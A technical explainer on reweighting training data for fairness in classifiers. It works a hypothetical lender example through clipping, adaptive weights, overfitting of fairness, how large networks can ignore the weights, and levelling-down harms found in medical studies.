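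Clipping prevents this by reducing any weight above a set maximum to that maximum. It also weakens the correction, mainly for the examples the weights were meant to help most. Suppose the lender clips Blum and Stangl's weight of 4 to 2. B's effective sample size rises from 128 to 180, and the classifier still approves the promising half, because its positive labels have a total weight of 72 against 64 for the negative ones. But the classifier's estimate of that half's chance of being creditworthy drops from 69% to 53%, when the true figure is 90%. If the lender clipped the weight to 1.7, the positive total would fall to 61 and the classifier would refuse everyone in B again.

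In Jiang and Nachum's loop, the limit has to apply to λ. Their formula keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so capping the weights at 1 would have no effect, and the ratio between the weights on positive and negative labels could still grow without limit. Their proof that the classifier approaches the true labels assumes a cap on λ, called Λ, and the bound on its squared error contains the factor 1 + e^(KΛ), where K is the number of fairness constraints. With one constraint, raising the cap from 1 to 3 makes that factor almost six times as large. A developer who sets a cap should check whether λ has reached it, because the loop may then have stopped adjusting the weights before closing the fairness gap.

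### Weights in proportion to error

Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, warn that giving each example a weight proportional to the model's error on it can make training very unstable, and that training may never converge. They don't test the claim, but it holds for the lender's data. The first model gives applicants in B's promising half a 36% chance of a positive label, so its error is 0.64 on each of the 36 positive labels and 0.36 on each of the 64 negative ones. With those errors as weights, the positive and negative labels each have a total weight of 23.04, so the next model gives a chance of exactly 50%. Its errors are all equal, which makes the weights equal, and the model after that returns to 36%. The same happens in every set of applicants, in A as well as B, so the loop alternates for ever between reproducing the recorded rates and giving everyone a 50% chance.

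Chai and Wang instead fix the total weight c of each group and choose the weights within it that maximise

Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ − α · Σ wᵢ²

The first part favours examples with a high loss. The second part penalises uneven weights. Since the total is fixed, a small sum of squares is the same thing as a large effective sample size, so α sets how much of that size the developer wants to keep. The solution is

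wᵢ = max((lossᵢ − t) / 2α, 0)

where t is the threshold that makes the weights add up to c. A very small α puts all the weight on the single worst example, and a very large one makes the weights equal. Chai and Wang also add a penalty for moving the model far from its previous settings, and they stop when the weights barely change from one round to the next. They cite an earlier proof, by Lu and colleagues, that such a procedure converges if the training objective meets certain conditions and α is suitable.

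If the lender treats each combination of group and label as a separate group and gives each a total weight of 400, B's positive labels get a weight of about 10 each and its negative ones about 2.5. This ratio of 4 is the same as Blum and Stangl's, and the classifier approves B's promising half. Nearly all of the effect comes from the fixed totals, since with α = 1 the weights within each combination differ by only about one unit. If the lender used only A and B as groups, the totals would no longer favour B's positive labels, and the classifier would still refuse everyone in B.

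On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, Chai and Wang's method cut the gap in approval rates from 22.3 to 1.8 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates from 21.1 to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.4%. On Adult, it cut the true positive gap from 14.6 to 1.7 points but barely changed the approval gap, which fell from 18.4 to 17.1. The method doesn't target a fairness measure, so the developer has to check afterwards which gaps it has narrowed.

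### Fairness that doesn't carry over to new people

A loop that stops as soon as the gap closes may stop at the edge of the range of λ that works, especially if its steps are small. With a step size of 0.1, the lender's λ stops at 0.60, just above the minimum of 0.58. Suppose the lender retrained with that λ on a new sample of 100 people from B's promising half. The number with positive labels would vary by chance, typically between about 31 and 41, and the classifier would refuse that half of B in nearly 50% of such samples. At λ = 0.80, where a step size of 1 ends, it would do so in about one sample in six. At 1.88, in the middle of the range, the risk is negligible. The middle is therefore a safer place to stop, although the effective sample size for B falls from 185 at λ = 0.60 to 95 there.

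Hu and colleagues measured how much of the fairness that methods achieve in training carries over to new data. The table gives gaps on Adult in percentage points.

| Measure | Jiang and Nachum's loop: training, test | FairBatch: training, test | Adaptive priority reweighing (Hu and colleagues): training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 0.01, 1.19 | 0.37, 2.18 | 0.02, 0.08 |
| Demographic parity | 0.01, 1.01 | 0.39, 1.18 | 0.02, 0.14 |
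| Equalized odds | 3.44, 3.69 | 4.54, 5.28 | 0.89, 0.87 |

Jiang and Nachum's loop almost eliminated two of the gaps on the training data, but on new people they were about one percentage point. Hu and colleagues attribute this to giving everyone with the same group and label the same weight. They say this leaves many people close to the cut-off, where a small difference between the training data and new data changes the decision.

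Their own method therefore gives more weight to the people near the cut-off. It first adjusts a weight for each combination of group and label:

new weight = old weight × (expected + α) / (observed + α)

For demographic parity, "expected" is the number of people who received a given prediction times the size of the group. "Observed" is the total number of people times the number in the group who received that prediction. The constant α damps the change. Within each combination, the method distributes the weight in proportion to exp(−η × distance from the cut-off). Hu and colleagues call η the step size, but it sets how strongly the method favours people near the cut-off.

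Without α, the lender's formula would divide by zero, because its first classifier approves nobody in B and the observed number is 0. With α at 1,000, a positive label in B would count 135 times as much as a negative one after a single update, and the classifier would approve everyone in B. With α at 10,000, the ratio is 14.5 and the method works. Hu and colleagues found that α usually mattered little, probably because the expected and observed numbers grow with the square of the number of records. An α of 10,000 is large for 1,000 applicants but negligible for the tens of thousands of records in Adult.

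Giving more weight to people near the cut-off can also give more weight to wrong labels. At η = 1.2, which is about the best value for equal opportunity on Adult, the weight of the negative labels in B's promising half would rise from 64 to 79, because that half is closer to the cut-off than the other. Most of those labels are wrong. For the classifier to approve that half, positive labels would then have to count at least 2.13 times as much as negative ones, up from 1.78. Hu and colleagues also found that too large an η hurt both accuracy and fairness.

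Their small test gaps may be somewhat optimistic. They report choosing the settings by cross-validation on the training data, with α between 0 and 10,000. But the parity gap of 0.09 points in their main results on the synthetic dataset is also the lowest value in a sweep on the test data, where it occurred at an α of 400 million. This suggests that the test data may have influenced the choice of settings.

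Some increase in the gap from training to test is unavoidable, because the gap is an absolute value and chance alone keeps it above zero. Suppose the lender's classifier had a true positive rate of exactly 90% in both groups. On a new sample with 400 positive labels in A and 40 in B, the measured gap would still average about 4 points.

Other research shows that small groups and small datasets make the problem worse. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS with ordinary training and with three methods that penalise unfairness. All four were less fair on test data than on training data, especially when there were few training examples, and some of the fairness methods doubled the difference. The researchers prove a bound on it for demographic parity that grows with

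1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. It also grows with the amount of information that the trained model carries about the people in its training data. For the lender, the group term is 0.0062. If B had 50 members instead of 200, out of the same 1,000 applicants, it would be 0.0203, more than three times as large. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label, which for the lender is B's 40 positive labels.

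Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and sex as the group, this cut one method's test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 and another's from 0.098 to 0.008, but a third's only from 0.136 to 0.126. Balancing the batches is a form of reweighting, so the improvement may come partly from a smaller gap in training rather than from better transfer to new people.

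Bastian and colleagues work with guarantees for the gap itself. They extend an earlier bound, by Oneto and colleagues, to several fairness measures. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a classifier that draws at random from a mixture,

true gap ≤ training gap + √((KL + ln(4√m_A / δ)) / 2m_A) + √((KL + ln(4√m_B / δ)) / 2m_B)

Here m_A and m_B are the numbers of people behind each group's rate, and KL measures how far training has moved the mixture from one that the developer fixed before seeing the data. Even if KL and the training gap were both zero, the lender could guarantee with 95% confidence only that its parity gap is below 20 points. For the equal opportunity gap, which it measures on 400 people in one group and 40 in the other, the limit is about 37 points. Bastian and colleagues derive tighter bounds, including some for single classifiers, and train models to minimise the bounds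 directly. This training gives less weight to a low gap when it is measured on few people.

### Choosing the round on held-out data

The usual way to guard against overfitting is to measure each round's classifier on held-out data and keep the one that does best. Jiang and Nachum note that their loop can also fit λ on a validation set. Another reason to stop early with large neural networks is that the weights on training examples can lose their influence as training goes on.

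The held-out data must contain enough people from the smallest group. If the lender set aside a fifth of its records, it would have 40 members of B, only 8 of them with positive labels. For a true positive rate of 90%, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a classifier that refuses all of B from one that approves the promising half, but too imprecise to choose between two rounds whose gaps differ by 3 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 144 positive labels from B, or about 720 held-out members.

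Comparing many rounds makes this worse, because the round with the smallest measured gap is often smallest by chance in the held-out sample, and its gap will usually be larger on new people. Cross-validation helps by splitting the data into, say, five parts and holding out each in turn, so all 40 of B's positive labels contribute to the estimate. The developer still needs a separate test set for the final figure, and shouldn't use it to make any choice.

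The rule for choosing a round matters as much as the held-out sample. The lender's held-out labels come from the same officers as its training labels, so choosing the round with the highest accuracy would usually mean keeping the unweighted classifier. The lender could instead set the largest acceptable gap between groups beforehand and choose the most accurate round within that limit.

### A procedure for setting a schedule

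1. Before the first round, set aside a test set and divide the rest for cross-validation. Keep the same share of each combination of group and label in every part.
2. Start with λ at 0, or at the value that matches fixed weights. Choose a step size that changes λ by between 0.2 and 0.5 in the first update. For the lender, that means a step size between 0.5 and 1.25.
3. Halve the step whenever the gap changes sign.
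4. Set a minimum effective sample size for the smallest group and cap λ where the group reaches it. If λ ends at the cap with the gap still open, collect more data on the group or use another method instead of raising the cap.
5. Stop the loop when the cross-validated gap is no larger than its standard error, because further rounds would mostly fit noise.
6. Sweep λ from 0 to well past the value that the loop found. Choose one from the middle of the range where the gap stays closed, as long as it respects the cap.
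7. Retrain once with that λ and measure the result on the test set, using labels that someone has checked independently if any exist.

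## Why large networks can ignore the weights

The schedules described so far work only if changing λ changes the classifier. It may not change much when the classifier is a neural network large enough to fit every training example, because long training can produce almost the same classifier whatever the example weights are.

A network can't ignore the weights on the lender's data, because each of the four sets contains people with identical features and different labels. No classifier can match both labels, so the weights determine which one it predicts. Real applicants are rarely identical. If the records include exact incomes, dates and account histories, a large network can match every decision the officers made, including the wrong ones, whatever the weights are.

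### Two points on a line

Suppose every example has a single feature, with all negative examples at −1 and all positive ones at 3. A logistic regression scores position x as ax + b and approves if the score is positive, so its boundary is where the score is zero. Any boundary between −1 and 3 classifies every example correctly.

An example's margin is its score counted in the direction of its label, which is 3a + b for the positive examples and a − b for the negative ones. Once the margins are fairly large, the logarithmic loss of each example is close to e^(−margin). If the positive examples have total weight w₊ and the negative ones w₋, the total loss is about

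w₊ · e^(−(3a + b)) + w₋ · e^(−(a − b))

For a given slope a, the offset b with the lowest loss puts the boundary at

1 − ln(w₊/w₋) / (2a)

With equal weights the boundary is at 1, halfway between the two points. If the positive examples weigh 100 times as much, the boundary is at 0.54 for a slope of 5, 0.77 for a slope of 10 and 0.95 for a slope of 50. Training keeps making the slope steeper, because a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the boundary moves to 1 whatever the weights, as long as they are positive. A weight of 100 makes the margin of the positive examples larger by ln 100 = 4.6, and this difference stays fixed while both margins grow without limit.

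Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a linear boundary can separate the data, training by gradient descent approaches the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, regardless of the weights. They extended this to neural networks under further assumptions. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument. A weight of 100 is equivalent to 100 copies of an example, and adding copies at the same point doesn't move the midpoint between the two classes' nearest examples.

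The weights still affect the path training takes to its final solution, and reaching that solution can take a very long time. The slope grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each extra unit of slope takes about seven times as many steps as the one before. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks train long enough for the weights to stop mattering.

### Experiments on weights and model size

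Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early on, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more pictures as dogs. The difference faded, and for most weights the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave the same answer for a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which vary less than single runs, so the weights may have mattered slightly more than these figures suggest.

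Flipping 5% of the training labels in each class made little difference, because the network could still fit all of them. So a network that has memorised the officers' mistakes in historical data no longer responds to weights meant to counteract them.

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four, when the weights would still have had an effect. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cats and dogs test with three runs per setting and found that the weights' effect had disappeared after about 230 epochs.

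In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes, weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size, and measured the worst-group error on test data. An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit all its training data.

| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit all the training data |
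|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error improved with size on both datasets. Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by arguing that models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. A large network can predict hair colour from gender and memorise the few blond men, which fits the training data just as well as learning to recognise hair would. A small network can't memorise the blond men, so when they carry a large weight it has to learn a rule that works for them too. In a simulation with groups of equal size, larger models no longer did worse.

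Larger models don't always do worse on small groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed models that predict a number and found that larger ones always did better for the minority when the two groups follow different rules. They also cite broader experiments by Pham and others in which larger networks helped the worst-off group or left it no worse off. These findings concern unweighted training, so they don't contradict the evidence that weights lose their effect.

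### Weights updated during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that adjusting the weights during training often doesn't keep them effective, in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM means ordinary unweighted training). Their result covers group DRO as well as fixed weights.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained to minimise squared error. Each training step adds a combination of the training examples to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the proportions. Only one of the parameter settings these steps can reach fits every example. If the training error goes to zero, the model must have reached that setting, whatever weights were used.

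Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks for squared error, and prove a similar result for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. The theorems assume that training runs for a very long time, and most of the results also assume that every weight settles at a value above zero. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not behave like the very wide ones in the proof.

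Suppose the lender's network has fitted all 1,000 records and, in effect, gives each new applicant the label of the most similar past applicant, whatever weights the iterative loop assigns. It approves 36% of new applicants from B's promising half and 4% from the unpromising half, or 20% of B overall, compared with 50% of A.

If the loop measures equal opportunity on the training data, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the weights never change. Among new applicants, the true positive rates are 82% for A and 33% for B. If the loop measures demographic parity on the training data, B's approval rate is 24 points below the overall rate in every round. With a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.24 each round, but the gap doesn't close. Eventually the weights become so extreme that training can't fit B's negative labels in the time available, and the network may start approving nearly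 everyone in B.

### Regularization and early stopping

L2 regularization penalizes large parameters. In the two-point example, it stops the slope from growing, so the boundary stays where the weights moved it. But the size of the correction depends on the penalty as well as the weights. Weights of 100 to 1 move the boundary by 0.46 if the penalty holds the slope at 5, and by only 0.23 if it holds the slope at 10.

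Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They object that nobody has a principled way to choose a penalty that gives the intended correction. Zhai and colleagues prove that unless the penalty is large enough to visibly worsen the fit to the training data, the network stays close to the one that training without weights or a penalty would produce. In Vo's experiments, the penalty restored the weights' effect when the classes were the same size but made no difference when one was much smaller, which is when developers usually want weights.

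Early stopping is easier to apply. In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) trained weighted networks of different widths on CelebA, following the setup of Sagawa and colleagues, but kept each network from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The best weighted network reached 85.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best in the earlier experiments.

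### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so even a large weight changes the margin by only a small, fixed amount. They replace it with a loss that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/margin once the margin is above 1.

In the example with two points, the loss for a given slope is then lowest when each point's distance from the boundary is proportional to the square root of its weight. If the positive point has 100 times the weight of the negative point, it is 10 times as far from the boundary, which stays at −0.64 however steep the slope becomes.

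Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on a small sample of CelebA in which one group had only 33 images. They trained every network until it fitted all its training examples. Weights had little effect with the ordinary loss, and the new loss with weights beat the ordinary loss by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. Exaggerating the weights, for example by squaring them on CelebA, helped further. When they stopped training early, the new loss was clearly better only on the cats and dogs. The new loss is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to train to a perfect fit.

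Lu and colleagues keep the exponential loss but multiply the score inside it by a factor for each group, a method they call importance tempering. A small group gets a smaller factor, so the network needs a larger margin on its examples to reach the same loss. If the positive examples in the two-point case get a factor of one half, their margin must be twice that of the negative examples, and the boundary settles at 0.33.

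The table gives accuracy on the worst group without strong regularization. The CIFAR-10 row uses ten classes of photographs, five of which have 100 times as many examples as the others.

| Dataset and network | No weights | Weights | Group DRO | Tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 21.5% | 33.2% | not reported | 57.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 41.1% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| CelebA, WideResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 90.6% |
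| MultiNLI, BERT | 65.7% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiNLI, BERT Large | 74.0% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 78.9% |

Ordinary weights doubled the worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so the networks trained on it had not reached the point where weights stop working. On MultiNLI, the weights had almost no effect. For classes of unequal size, Lu and colleagues derive factors proportional to the square root of the class size. When the network relies on a misleading shortcut, the developer has to find the factors by trial and error.

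### What the majority pays

Methods that demand larger margins for a small group perform worse on the large one. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error...*, calculated this effect for linear models that fit all their training data. Their "weights" rescale the labels, rather than multiplying the loss, so that minority examples need a larger margin. The data have one genuine feature and one misleading feature of about equal strength, and the minority is the examples where the misleading feature points to the wrong label.

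Up to constants, each group's error falls as e^(−k·s), where s measures how strong the features are relative to the noise. With n₊ majority and n₋ minority examples out of n, the values of k are

- without adjustment: n₊²/n for the majority and n₋²/n for the minority
- with margins in inverse proportion to group size: n₊n₋/n for both

In a dataset of 200 examples with 10 from the minority, the adjustment raises the minority's k from 0.5 to 9.5 and lowers the majority's from 180.5 to 9.5. If the features are strong, both groups' errors are tiny and the majority's barely rises, but if they are weak, the majority's error rises noticeably. Adding a penalty on large parameters changes only the constants, so it doesn't remove the trade-off.

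### Discarding majority examples

Giving examples a weight of zero can move the boundary even when giving them a very small weight does not. Suppose some positive examples were at 3 and others at 5. Any weights above zero would leave the boundary at 1, but a weight of zero on the examples at 3 would remove them and move the boundary to 2.

Developers can also cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which is called subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training data when they did this. A large network trained on that sample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Subsampling also changed Byrd and Lipton's networks when weights did not, and Wang and colleagues found it a strong competitor to their new loss.

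The lender's smallest combination of group and label is B's positive labels, with 40 records, so subsampling would keep 40 records from each combination, or 160 of the 1,000. B's promising half would have 36 positive labels and about 16 negative ones. A network that copies the most similar past applicant would approve 69% of new applicants from that half and 14% from the other. B's approval rate would rise from 20% to 42%. The share of its creditworthy applicants who get loans would rise from 33% to 64%, a large improvement but still well below the 90% that the weighted classifier achieved in the original example.

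### Retraining only the last layer

The final layer of a network combines the features that the earlier layers compute. In last-layer retraining, the developer trains the whole network as usual, then replaces the final layer with one fitted to held-out data. The method relies on the earlier layers having learned the useful features as well as the shortcuts. It takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, and the developer needs to know group membership only for the people in the held-out data.

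*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated why this works, using pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT models on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Retraining helped when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data, and didn't help when the balance was the same. The experiments didn't support the initial hypothesis that retraining pushes the new layer towards the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, and the new layer approached that boundary extremely slowly.

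Their result suggests that the developer should balance the held-out set by choosing which examples to include rather than weighting them. Weights may be less dependable because the final layer can itself be overparameterized. For example, ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its final layer, while the held-out set for Waterbirds contains only about 960 images.

### Pretrained and language models

Most developers now briefly fine-tune a large pretrained model, so the proofs about endless training are a poor guide to their results. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) still lists reweighting among the most prominent tools.

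*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) compared weighting rules for training text that contains far more standard wording than material the model is supposed to learn. On one collection, balanced weights raised the score for learning the new material to about 0.95, from 0.905 with a method that behaved like ordinary fine-tuning.

*PriFT* (2026) weighted tokens (word fragments) while fine-tuning models to answer medical questions. Weights calculated from a frozen copy of the original model consistently worked better than weights from the model in training, whose predictions shift as it learns. This suggests a risk in reweighting loops that calculate weights from the current model's errors. If that model fits its training data almost perfectly, its errors there carry little information.

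Both studies weight pieces of text, not groups of people, so they don't show that weights would close a gap between groups. The best-supported way to close such a gap in a large pretrained network is to retrain its last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The evidence comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, and it concerns under-represented groups with mostly reliable labels. If the lender's held-out labels come from the same officers, the lender has to balance the combinations of group and label, for the same reason it had to give B's positive labels extra weight.

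### Recognising the failure

A developer can recognise the problem when training error is close to zero in every group and the gaps between groups on held-out people don't change with the weights. To check, the developer can train some networks with equal weights and others with very uneven ones, using several random starting values for each set. If networks from different sets disagree no more than networks from the same set, the weights aren't affecting the predictions.

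Logistic regression rarely ignores the weights when it is trained on a table of thousands of people and a few dozen features, because people with similar features have different labels and the model can't fit them all. Vo trained a logistic regression on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. The regression's boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs, while a small neural network separated the crescents completely whatever the weights.

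Ionescu and colleagues give the exact effect of Kamiran and Calders' weights on a logistic regression that includes group membership. In large samples, if the model has the right form and no penalty, the weights shift the log-odds of a positive prediction for everyone in a group by

logit(overall base rate) − logit(group's base rate)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the lender, this is +1.15 for B and −0.24 for A, and more training doesn't wear the shift away.

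The weights can also fail on tabular data. A logistic regression with more columns than rows can usually fit every training label, and so can a decision tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label.

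## Checking who gained and who lost

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups' rates. It narrows just as much when the group that was ahead gets worse as when the group that was behind improves. To find out whom the weights helped, a developer has to compare each group's own rates before and after reweighting.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where the worst mistake is usually a missed case. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier fails to flag. It equals one minus the true positive rate.

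### A smaller gap at a minority's expense

Ionescu and colleagues tested Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights on simulated people whose labels were all correct, so any harm had to come from the weights. Group B had a 10% risk of the predicted event. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population and had a risk of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, which gives six conditions. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they drew 10,000 people per condition, trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of them, with and without the weights, and measured the results on the rest.

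When the two groups had the same risk, the weights changed almost nothing. When A was a minority with the higher risk, the weights narrowed a logistic regression's gap in miss rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But A's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while B's fell only from about 41% to 39%. The rise in A's miss rate accounts for 74% of the narrowing and amounts to about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of A.

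| Size of the higher-risk group | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 points (A) or 5.3 points (B) | 48 or 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show this loss. In a population of 10,000, with 2,000 people in the minority and 8,000 in the majority, the weights add about 16 missed cases in the minority and remove about 17 in the majority, so the total barely changes. Accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and condition. A hospital that looked only at accuracy and the gap would see an improvement with no apparent downside.

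### Why small groups move furthest

The reason lies in the shift that the weights give a group's log-odds in a logistic regression, logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate). The overall rate is an average over everyone, so it lies close to the larger group's rate and far from the smaller group's. With a minority at 13.5% and a majority at 10%, it is 10.7%, and the shifts are

- minority: logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −0.26
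- majority: logit(0.107) − logit(0.10) = +0.08

Without weights, the classifier flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. Weighting raises that cut-off to about 57% for the minority and lowers it to 48% for the majority. The damage also depends on how many cases lie close to the cut-off, which is why B lost more than A when the groups were equal in size.

The same arithmetic helps a minority group whose risk is lower than the majority's. The minority's log-odds rose by 0.32 and its miss rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's miss rate rose by 2.0 points.

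The weights raised the miss rate of a higher-risk minority with all six classifiers, by between 3.9 and 6.2 points. The decision tree gave the most troubling result. It had almost no gap in miss rates without the weights (0.3 points), so applying them routinely would have created the kind of problem they were meant to solve, a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

The simulations assumed that the other features were independent of group membership, which is rarely true of real records. They used one cut-off and didn't compare the weights with other corrections. They also set the weights once instead of in rounds, and these fixed weights only halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 points to 2.1. A loop that aimed at demographic parity would keep adjusting the weights until it closed the rest of the gap, so it would probably harm a higher-risk minority more. The simulated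 labels were also correct, so the results don't cover cases where the weights undo a real bias.

### The same pattern in patient records

In postpartum depression, which groups a model harms depends heavily on the label it predicts. Women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive a diagnosis, so a model that predicts recorded diagnoses underestimates their risk. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) instead predicted the result of a screening questionnaire, using data on 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after a birth.

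On this label, minority patients had the higher rate of positive screens. Without weights, the models flagged them 23.8 points more often than non-Hispanic White patients and had a miss rate 18.4 points lower for them. Kamiran and Calders' weights, which made White patients' few positive screens count for more, cut the gap in flagging to 2.2 points and left minority patients with a miss rate 1.8 points higher than White patients. Wong and colleagues warn that the weights may bring back the bias that their choice of label had avoided.

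Reweighting is easier to justify when the label comes from treatment records. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a postpartum depression model for clinical use, acknowledges that its hospital's recorded rates probably reflect who received treatment rather than who was ill. The model's developers tried three versions of the weights.

A much larger study, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026), used 366,825 US records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction from 2015 to 2019 to predict which patients would drop out early. Clinics could use such predictions to decide whom to offer reminders, counselling or transport. The table gives results for boosted decision trees with three corrections: Kamiran and Calders' weights, exponentiated gradient (the fairness game of Agarwal and colleagues) and a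 separate cut-off for each group.

| Method | True positive rate: White, Black | False positive rate: White, Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.6%, 78.6% | 30.1%, 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Fixed weights | 59.5%, 60.6% | 33.7%, 36.9% | 62.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 74.9%, 76.3% | 49.9%, 54.2% | 63.4% |
| Separate cut-offs | 62.2%, 61.7% | 37.1%, 38.4% | 62.4% |

Black patients were 16% of the records and had the higher dropout rate, 60% against 53%. Ionescu and colleagues found the most harm in this combination, and the result here matches theirs. The weights narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 23.0 points to 1.1, but 82% of the narrowing came from a fall in Black patients' rate. For every 10,000 Black patients, the weighted model misses about 1,090 more who will drop out and raises about 800 fewer false alarms.

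Whether this harms Black patients depends on what a flag leads to. If it brings an offer of help, the weights reduced the help they would get. If it brings closer monitoring or makes staff expect failure, fewer flags may be a relief. Wang and colleagues treat the high false positive rate for Black patients as the main unfairness in the uncorrected model, and by that measure the weights worked. Exponentiated gradient closed most of the same gap by flagging far more White patients. The three corrected models look similar on a fairness chart, but using them would affect patients very differently.

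### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making one group worse off without helping anyone else. In their example, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients until there would be too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by flagging fewer White patients, but that leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

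They trace the problem to the way developers choose models. A fairness measure such as equal opportunity requires the same rate in every group but doesn't specify which rate. Developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and every group has some of those. The most accurate solution therefore usually raises the rate of the group that is behind and lowers the rate of the group that is ahead until the rates match.

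Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two open-source fairness toolkits. On the Adult census data, Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient improved the rate for the group that was behind and worsened it for the group that was ahead, for all three fairness measures they tried. On the German credit data, Kamiran and Calders' weights, in IBM's AI Fairness 360, also improved the rate for women and worsened it for men. Readers can't see these losses in reports that give only the gap between groups.

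Sometimes a fairness method helps no group. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods for image recognition improved equal opportunity by lowering every group's average true positive rate. None of the published methods the study reviewed had used held-out data to measure error rates, although large networks make almost no errors on their training data. Some of the apparent gains in fairness were probably just a general decline in performance.

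In a variant of the lender example, Kamiran and Calders' weights cause a small case of levelling down. The weights raise the share of positive labels that a set of A applicants needs for approval from 50% to 56%, which changes no decision in the original example. In the variant, 50 of A's applicants form a set in which 27 have positive labels, all of them correct. Ordinary training approves the set. With the weights, the positive labels weigh 23.8 in total and the negative ones 25.8, so the classifier refuses all 50. The 27 creditworthy people lose their loans, and no one in B gains from it.

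Blum and Stangl's weights avoid this. Kamiran and Calders' rule shifts A's log-odds by −0.24 and B's by +1.15, while Blum and Stangl's leaves A's unchanged and shifts B's by +1.39. Both rules shift B by 1.39 relative to A, so a developer can correct B's labels without affecting A. In Jiang and Nachum's loop, the multiplier λ falls below zero when a protected group's rate is above average. A developer who wants to avoid removing flags from a higher-risk minority can forbid negative values of λ.

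Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a similar idea, which they call levelling up. The developer sets a minimum rate that every group must reach, such as a true positive rate of 80%, and doesn't require equality above it.

One reply to their argument is that one person's gain can require another's loss. A clinic that can follow up at most 1,000 patients must withhold a place from one person to give it to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, since they object only to losses that don't help the group that is behind. A developer therefore has to know whether capacity is limited before calling a loss needless.

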